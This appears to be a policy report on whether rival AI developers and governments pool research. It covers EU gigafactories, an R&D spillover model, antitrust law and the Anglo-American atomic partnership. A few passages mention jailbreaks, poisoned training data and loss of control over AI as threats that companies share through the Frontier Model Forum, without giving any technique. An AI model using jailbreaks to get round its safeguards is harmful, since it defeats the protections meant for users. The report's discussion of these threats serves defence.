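On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Companies, cloud providers, investors and public bodies can bid together. A developer that trains a model in one of the centres can keep the model to itself, so the programme pools infrastructure without creating a shared model.

Published figures for the programme range from €1 billion to €30 billion because they count different things. Eighteen member states support it, and the Commission hopes to raise more than €30 billion, according to Loupia (2026) in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*. The public money on offer is €10 billion, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Half of this appears to be EU funding, since eWeek's *EU Launches €10B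 Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* lists up to €500 million each for four projects and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones. National governments would presumably supply the other half. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Private investors would have to provide the remaining €20 billion. Firm commitments came to only about €1 billion when bidding opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

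The programme has grown but fallen behind schedule. In December 2025 the Commission was planning five gigafactories and expected to open the call in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to name the winners in early 2027. The sites should open within 18 months of the winners signing their contracts. If they sign in spring 2027, the sites should open by autumn 2028, more than a year after EFAI begins work. CFG had expected the gigafactories to provide EFAI's large-scale compute, but EFAI will have to start on existing public supercomputers.

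The leaders will also have built larger clusters by then. Seven sites for €30 billion would cost about €4.3 billion each, a quarter of the $20.6 billion that the Oxford memo projects for the largest single cluster in 2028. Most of the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, though the terms also allow for European suppliers.

Canada has joined the European effort in a limited way. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reported in November that Canadian researchers and start-ups had gained access to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to the other EU-funded machines. According to the article, Europe and Canada together still lag behind the giant data centres in the United States. The agreement shows that a country outside the EU can join in European computing.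 This matters to CFG, which wants Canada, Switzerland and Britain as partners in the laboratory too.

### Industrial projects

The European projects with the most members are about using AI in industry. In September 2026, 19 EU countries started IPCEI-AI, an "important project of common European interest", which is a legal route for governments to give subsidies that EU rules would otherwise restrict. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that more than €10 billion is "to flow" into industrial technology, but this is a statement of intent and doesn't show how much money is already in national budgets. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, gives autonomous production lines, precision robots, product design and the management of telephone networks as examples. It also stresses that European companies need access to AI models, data and compute,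 so the project could support developers indirectly, as customers or suppliers.

Eight companies made a separate pledge at the Paris summit where EFAI began. They are Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists what they intend to do:

- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe to run advanced models.
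- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for designing vehicles and simulating safety tests.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on low-emission aircraft.

The vehicle project involves building models jointly, but these would be specialised models for a few industries. The computing capacity is the only part of the pledge that bears directly on general-purpose frontier AI, and Mistral is the only one of the eight that mainly develops such models.

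The pledge became known for a figure of €150 billion a year, which is the French presidency's estimate of how much the projects might add to Europe's annual economic output by 2030–2035. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit* (2026) reported that the projects "could generate up to 150 billion euros a year", which readers could easily mistake for investment or revenue. A more useful number is the €3 billion that another 80 companies attached to about 30 projects of their own, or around €100 million per project. The Commission is also working on a fund to invest in European technology companies.

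### Donated access for scientists

The largest venture between the US government and AI companies is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in scientific research. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*. The credits let researchers use the companies' existing products up to a set value. They may cost the companies much less than that value, and they give the government no claim on the models.

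Even so, EFAI's private money and planned computing time come to about €2 billion over five years at the price assumed above, almost exactly the value of the American credits. Scientists in the Genesis Mission can use some of the best existing models straight away, while EFAI's researchers have to build theirs. But the credits will run out, and EFAI's members would keep whatever the laboratory produces.

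The EU has a similar scheme, called RAISE, for its own scientists. Companies and foundations donate models, computing time, software, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Mistral and Google DeepMind, which compete to build general-purpose models, can both take part without sharing their research with each other.

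## When would rival AI companies pool their research, and what stops them?

None of the ventures described so far combines the research of two leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each train their own models and keep most of their methods secret, although they have at least four reasons to work together.

Cost is the most obvious motive. If each of the three paid for its own leading training run in 2027, they would spend a total of $8.4 billion at the Oxford memo's projected price, much of it on duplicate work. Sharing pre-training would save them up to $5.6 billion. That is less than 1% of what Brookings expects five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026, so cost is a stronger motive for smaller developers than for the leaders.

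Companies also lose some of the value of their research when others copy it. Researchers change employers, and products reveal something about how they work. Distilling a company's model lets a competitor build a similar one far more cheaply, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* explains. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that one of the bill's sponsors said staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that copying rewards stealing over innovation. A company that expects its rivals to have its discoveries within months might prefer to share the cost of the research with them.

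Safety problems often affect all developers. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models, and companies that have to discover it separately repeat each other's work. A company also loses few customers when a rival's model becomes safer, so safety research is easier to share than research that makes models more capable.

The last motive is fear of a late-stage race, in which companies close to AGI skip precautions to finish first. In an essay about AI systems that improve their successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare pointed out that this was an unusual thing for a market leader to say about its most profitable products.

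### A model of research that leaks

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, the economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) showed that joint research can lead two competitors to do more research or less, depending on the spillover, which is the share of one firm's research that benefits the other without payment.

Two identical firms sell the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity they sell, so it falls as they sell more. Each unit costs A to make before any research. If firm 1 does x₁ units of research, its own unit cost falls by x₁ and its rival's by βx₁, where the spillover β is between 0 and 1. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore A − x₁ − βx₂. Research costs each firm γx²/2, so each further reduction in unit cost is more expensive than the last.

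The firms choose their research first and then compete on quantity. Working backwards from the second stage, firm 1 sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

The important term is (2β − 1)x₂, the effect of the rival's research on firm 1. That research lowers firm 1's costs but also makes the rival a stronger competitor. In this market, a cut in a firm's own cost affects its sales twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's cost. The help is therefore worth 2β and the harm 1, so firm 1 gains from its rival's research only if β is above one half.

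Firm 1 earns bq₁² before it pays for research. A firm that decides alone increases its research until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

γx = (2/9b) × (2 − β) × [(a − A) + (1 + β)x].

Firms that decide together also count the effect on the partner, which adds 2β − 1 to the middle factor and turns 2 − β into 1 + β:

γx = (2/9b) × (1 + β) × [(a − A) + (1 + β)x].

Nothing else changes, so cooperating firms do more research exactly when 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, which means when β is above one half. Solving the two equations gives each firm's research:

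- separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Suppose a − A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2. The table shows the results for three levels of spillover. It also includes a case that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin analysed, in which the firms cooperate on sales as well as research and so act as a monopoly.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
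| Research per firm, separate | 26.3 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| Research per firm, joint research | 15.9 | 22.2 | 31.3 |
| Research per firm, joint research and sales | 18.3 | 26.1 | 37.8 |
| Total output, separate | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| Total output, joint research | 79.4 | 88.9 | 104.2 |
| Total output, joint research and sales | 61.0 | 69.6 | 84.0 |

When the spillover is small (β = 0.2), the partners agree to do less research than they would separately, because most of it only takes sales from each other. When the spillover is large (β = 0.8), they do almost twice as much. Cooperation raises profits per firm from 1,231 to 1,323 at β = 0.2 and from 1,616 to 1,736 at β = 0.8. Because the firms gain either way, their enthusiasm for a joint project is weak evidence for a regulator that customers will benefit. Customers do best when the spillover is large and the firms share research but still compete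 for sales. If the firms also coordinate sales, they do the most research at β = 0.8 but sell less than they would with no cooperation.

The 1988 model keeps the spillover, β, the same whether or not the firms cooperate, so partners coordinate how much research they do but share no more of it than before. A joint AI laboratory would share its results, which would raise β. If two companies went from β = 0.2 working separately to β = 0.8 working together, each would increase its research from 26.3 to 31.3 and its profit from 1,231 to 1,736. The case for sharing results is therefore stronger than the case for only coordinating budgets.

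### Where AI differs from the model

Spillover in frontier AI is hard to measure. The best open models trail the frontier by only a short time, which suggests that a lot leaks, but this is partly due to their developers' own research. Much of the leakage also goes to developers who would not be partners. If Anthropic and OpenAI pooled their research, Chinese companies could still distil their models, and the two companies would still fund discoveries that others use.

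The model also assumes that both firms stay in business and that a slightly better firm earns slightly more. In AI, the winner may earn far more than its rival, particularly if the first company with a very capable system can use it to speed up its own research. Each company then has an added reason to do research, to take the prize from its rival. That reason disappears when they decide together, because one partner's gain is the other's loss. Companies therefore do more research when they decide separately but not when they decide together, and β has to be well above one half before cooperation increases the total. People who fear a race might welcome less research, but the 1988 model leaves out safety and accidents, which are the subject of race models.

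A large prize also makes it harder to form a partnership. A company that believes it will win has little reason to accept an equal share, and its partners would not want to give it a larger one. This problem cannot arise in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, which assumes identical firms. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000) extended the model to firms of different sizes in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin described their analysis as "very partial". It also treats research as a purchase with a guaranteed result, whereas AI developers often cannot tell which experiment will work.

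Real companies can also share some research and keep the rest to themselves. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that do both, and finds that joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of their research. The joint share rises with spillovers and with how much the partners tell each other. AI companies could use this kind of arrangement by sharing pre-training while competing on finished products.

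### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI has made a stronger written commitment to cooperate with rivals than its competitors have. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warns of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

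The promise in OpenAI's charter leaves OpenAI to decide whether a competitor is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. It would have to judge this when it had the most to lose from an honest answer. The clause also applies only if the other project is ahead, so OpenAI never has to act on it if it always expects to finish first. With three American companies close together, two of them might qualify at once, and the charter gives no rule for choosing between them. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so "assisting" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over computers and model weights.

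The promise is now in doubt. The clause was on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company's April 2026 principles do not mention it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Also in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with helping one project reach AGI first. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

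### What the leading companies share

Companies share information about threats, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The members did not sign an agreement on sharing until March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats to frontier models, and "capabilities of concern". These categories do not include methods for making models more capable.

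The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has used this material to write guidance on cyber and biological risks. The Forum is assessing its own work in this report, which gives little sense of how much each company contributed. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools, and that confusing them leads to badly designed rules. Companies may be more willing to warn each other about a flaw if the warning does not also count as a report to a regulator.

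Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to share information about distillation. In terms of the 1988 model, they are trying to reduce β, the spillover between companies. A spillover gives companies a reason to pool their research, but also a reason to prevent the spillover, and so far they have chosen to try to prevent it. If they succeed, each will keep more of the value of its own discoveries and need a partner less.

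Joint testing has gone somewhat further than exchanging warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but the International Center for Law & Economics noted in comments to regulators that the evaluation covered only publicly available models. The center cited a suggestion that fear of competition law had kept unreleased models out. Commercial secrecy would also explain the limit, since few companies would let a competitor examine their next product even if the law plainly allowed it.

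Cooperation became more public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to restrain work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). None of them proposed training a model together.

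ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that an agreed slowdown would give customers less for their money. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that four executives publicly supported the same idea. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because companies have to consider the cost of defending against it.

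### What US law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on agreements between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Joint research usually falls under the rule of reason because it can create something that none of the partners would have made alone. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

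Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine research ventures. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, they are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop technical standards in 2004, but the 2004 extension does not protect the companies that take part in those organisations. Many research ventures, including Sematech, have registered under the act.

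This protection does not cover partners who exchange price, cost or sales information that the research does not require, or who agree on how to market their products. It also generally excludes agreements that stop members from doing other research, unless the restriction is needed to prevent misuse of the partners' secrets. Two companies could therefore share pre-training and sell competing products under the act, but they could not rely on it if they also promised to close their own frontier laboratories, as a single merged project would require. OpenAI's charter promise raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI may decide by itself to leave a market, but an agreement with a competitor to stop competing is among the riskiest it could sign.

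The number of remaining competitors matters too. Under guidelines from 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge a research venture if at least three other independent organisations could do comparable work. A joint laboratory run by two of the three leading American companies would leave only the third as a rival from that group, so the partners would have had to argue that SpaceXAI, Meta or Chinese developers could do comparable work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement on 23 February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include clear safe harbours in the replacement for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

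An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk than joint research, even if the motive is safety. In the Professional Engineers case of 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and held that the rule of reason does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful. Regulators have reason to be wary. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A similar agreement between AI companies could delay a dangerous model, but it could also delay a safeguard that one of them would otherwise have introduced to win customers.

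### EU rules on joint research

EU law reaches a similar result through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. To qualify for the exemption, an agreement must also contain only indispensable restrictions and leave enough competition in place. The Commission can fine companies that break the ban up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

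An EU regulation that took effect in July 2023 automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, and all partners must generally have full access to the final results. The partners may agree not to run rival projects in the same field during the joint research, which is more generous than the US act. They may not ban rival projects after the joint research ends, fix prices or, in most cases, limit output. A group of smaller European developers could meet these conditions fairly easily. Two of the largest American companies might together exceed 25%, in which case their agreement would not automatically be illegal, but they would have to justify it individually.

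European regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The companies had been allowed to discuss technical questions together, but not to agree to limit competition in this way. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement.

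### What an exemption could change

The companies disagree about whether they need more legal protection. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that developers fear liability but policymakers already have the tools to reassure them. Miller also thinks existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Legal uncertainty can still do harm. Just Security describes researchers who find a flaw that affects a competitor's model but must wait for company lawyers to study the facts of each case before contacting their counterparts there. Startups find such reviews harder to afford.

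The most specific proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July 2026 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). It would let companies exchange information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The bill counts both theft of model weights and systematic querying to copy a model's abilities as unauthorised access, so it would protect the work on distillation that companies already do through the Forum. The bill is about sharing warnings, so companies that wanted to train a model together would still depend on the 1984 act.

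Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal rated the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim. The Trump administration was hostile to broader requests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown as "moat-digging".

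Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a congressional exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies.

Two of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One of them asked for prompt replies but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another expert preferred guidance to a law because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

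Unlike a letter, an exemption from Congress could stop customers from suing. It could also make an agreed slowdown lawful, which guidance probably cannot do given the Professional Engineers ruling. But it would not bind European regulators, so companies that sell in the EU would still have to satisfy Article 101. It also would not give a company that expects to win any new reason to share its methods.

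Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already protect closer cooperation by sponsoring voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreed terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the work and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A joint frontier project might qualify if the government wanted one, but an administration that regards a request for safety talks as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to propose it.

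## What happened when Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research?

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada jointly developed the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Britain was initially ahead in the research but joined the project as a junior partner. In 1946, about a year after the war, the United States ended most of the sharing of atomic research. That year it also proposed an international agency to control the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country, but the agency was never created.

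### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need about one kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction (Sabine Lee, *Crucial?*, 2022). Physicists had assumed it would take tons, so the result made a bomb look possible for a country at war.

The British government asked a group of senior scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. The committee's July 1941 report used a more cautious figure of ten kilograms and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Prime Minister Winston Churchill approved a project before the official recommendations reached him, according to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*. The organisation that ran it was code-named Tube Alloys.

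The MAUD report also persuaded American officials, whose own research had lacked urgency. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or conduct it jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* blames British officials' confidence in their scientific lead and an imperial outlook that blinded them to the economics. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, objected on strategic grounds. He thought that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world, and he did not want Britain to depend on even a trusted neighbour. But Britain could not afford such a plant during the war, so staying separate did not give it the independence he wanted.

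### How the United States overtook its partner

American spending on atomic research grew quickly after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should agree to a merger while it still had something to contribute. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed on unrestricted sharing that summer but had not put it in writing. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that American officials could therefore be unaware of the policy or pretend to be.

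In December 1942, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the American programme, argued for cutting Britain off from American atomic research. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes his reasoning. Conant thought allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war, and that telling Britain how to produce material for a bomb would not help because Britain was not producing any. He accepted that Canada might respond by withholding uranium ore and heavy water, which some reactors need, but thought the United States could manage without them. He also thought restricting information would make secrets easier to keep. He and his colleague Vannevar Bush suspected that Britain was mainly interested in its postwar position. This was an early dispute over relative gains, meaning what one partner gains compared with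 the other.

That same month, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked the government for at least $315 million and clear instructions on exchanging information with the British. He pointed out in a letter to Roosevelt that Britain no longer had a large-scale programme at home. Roosevelt agreed to limit exchange to what Britain could use during the war. Britain stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In a February 1943 telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill complained that the US War Department still wanted British results but refused to reveal its own.

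British officials estimated that continuing alone would take a total of nearly £70 million, 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and up to five years for a reactor. At the wartime exchange rate, £70 million was about $280 million, less than Bush had just requested in a single budget. The Manhattan Project eventually cost nearly $2 billion, so the British estimate was probably too low as well as unaffordable. The officials unanimously advised trying again to cooperate with the Americans.

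By March 1943 Bush and Conant had concluded that a few British scientists could help with bomb design and uranium enrichment. Churchill also pressed Roosevelt, who agreed in May to resume exchange. Churchill reported in a telegram home that the decision was based on the weapon being ready for use in the current war (summarised by the Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Wellerstein attributes the change to Churchill's persuasion, but the Americans' interest in specific British scientists also helped.

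### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Its main terms, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information to third parties without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
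- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work.

The consent clauses gave the two countries equal rights, but the commercial clause favored the United States, which was paying for most of the work. Churchill had disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair. He mainly wanted the knowledge to build British weapons later.

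The agreement also restricted the exchange of information more than it appeared to. It promised "full and effective interchange" in research, but only between people working on the same part of the problem. It left exchange on the design and operation of large plants to case-by-case arrangements, so a partner without a plant had little right to learn how to build one. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Robert Norris explains that this wording allowed General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to withhold information. Groves kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, and barred the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal from information on plutonium chemistry.

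Britain gained much more at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. James Chadwick and later Peierls led the British mission there, and four of its members headed research groups. An official American history called Britain's contribution "in no sense vital". The engineering was overwhelmingly American, but that judgment gives too little weight to the MAUD report, which had persuaded the United States to take the bomb seriously. Lee finds that Americans have tended to understate British help and the British to exaggerate it.

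Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein concludes that Conant was right about the danger to secrecy but wrong that Britain had little to contribute. Americans also spied for the Soviet Union, so excluding Britain would have reduced the leaks but not ended them.

Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) finds that both governments respected the consent clause throughout the war. But Britain never tested whether it could refuse. The clause on third parties had a clearer effect. Britain had promised France some nuclear information in return for the use of French patents, but broke that promise in 1944 after the United States and Canada objected.

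### How Congress ended the exchange

Roosevelt made a broader promise in September 1944. According to the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944), full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt told almost nobody about the document, and someone apparently misfiled the American copy among naval papers. When the British cited it in June 1945, American officials could not find it. Bush complained in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he had learned of Roosevelt's general intentions only when the president discussed them in front of a British representative.

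Roosevelt died in April 1945. That November his successor, Harry Truman, joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Truman and Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, soon disagreed about what this meant. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help with its plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

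Congress then left little to negotiate. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control originally allowed some international exchange. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. According to Brown, the scandal strengthened the bill's opponents, and the section on "dissemination" of information became a section on "control" of information. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August, made passing on restricted atomic data punishable by death and had no exception for Britain. Some British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

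Congress had never seen the Quebec Agreement, so it did not knowingly break it. A Soviet spy had reported the terms to Moscow sixteen days after the signing, but the congressional committee on atomic energy did not learn of them until May 1947. Its members were angry that Britain could veto the use of American weapons.

Britain's one remaining source of leverage was uranium ore. Under a 1946 arrangement it received half of the new ore, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and its stocks were growing while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada reached a new understanding that replaced the Quebec Agreement, including the consent clause. The United States received most of the ore and in return agreed to technical exchange in nine areas. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted, because the McMahon Act still restricted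 cooperation.

### The British bomb and the renewed partnership

Attlee's government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Although Congress could stop new information from reaching Britain, British scientists had already learned much of what they needed from the wartime mission. They still had gaps in their knowledge, including in plutonium metallurgy, but they tested a bomb in October 1952.

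The test did not restore the partnership. The United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and Britain again had little that the United States needed. Cooperation resumed only after the Soviet Union's Sputnik launches in late 1957 made Americans feel vulnerable. President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan closer collaboration that October. Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement. Brown emphasises Sputnik and Macmillan's diplomacy, and the order of events supports him, since Eisenhower made his promise before the November test. That test may have made it easier for Congress to agree, because Britain had now discovered much of what the law was meant to protect.

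Britain's bargaining power therefore depended on how much the United States still needed from it, rather than on its earlier contributions. It was strongest in 1941, when Britain had the better research, and it recovered somewhat when the Americans needed particular scientists or uranium. The 1958 agreement lasted partly because Congress changed the law first, whereas Roosevelt's wartime promises, which did not last, bound neither Congress nor, in practice, his successor.

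### A plan for international ownership

Some American officials had worried that an exclusive partnership with Britain would provoke a third country. In his 1944 *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive), Bush warned that a closed Anglo-American partnership could drive Russia to develop the bomb secretly and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought scientific exchange among all countries would be safer. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

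The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to draft an American position. The committee relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public power administrator, and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to check every plant and guess how each government intended to use it.

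The report instead proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous facilities. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. This would make inspection simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs during the early ones.

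Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order of steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Establish international control | Ban atomic weapons |
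| American bombs | Dispose of them once controls work | Destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Each country keeps its own |
| Enforcement | Inspections, and no veto over punishment | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory and give up control of its nuclear industry while the United States kept its bombs. It also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. In 1947 it accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but still rejected international ownership.

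The UN commission approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could block it, and no treaty followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Some accounts hold Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, responsible because he had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. If he was determined to have a bomb, no wording could have saved the plan. The speed of the Soviet programme supports this view, but it doesn't prove that he would have refused every offer, because the United States never offered to give up its monopoly early.

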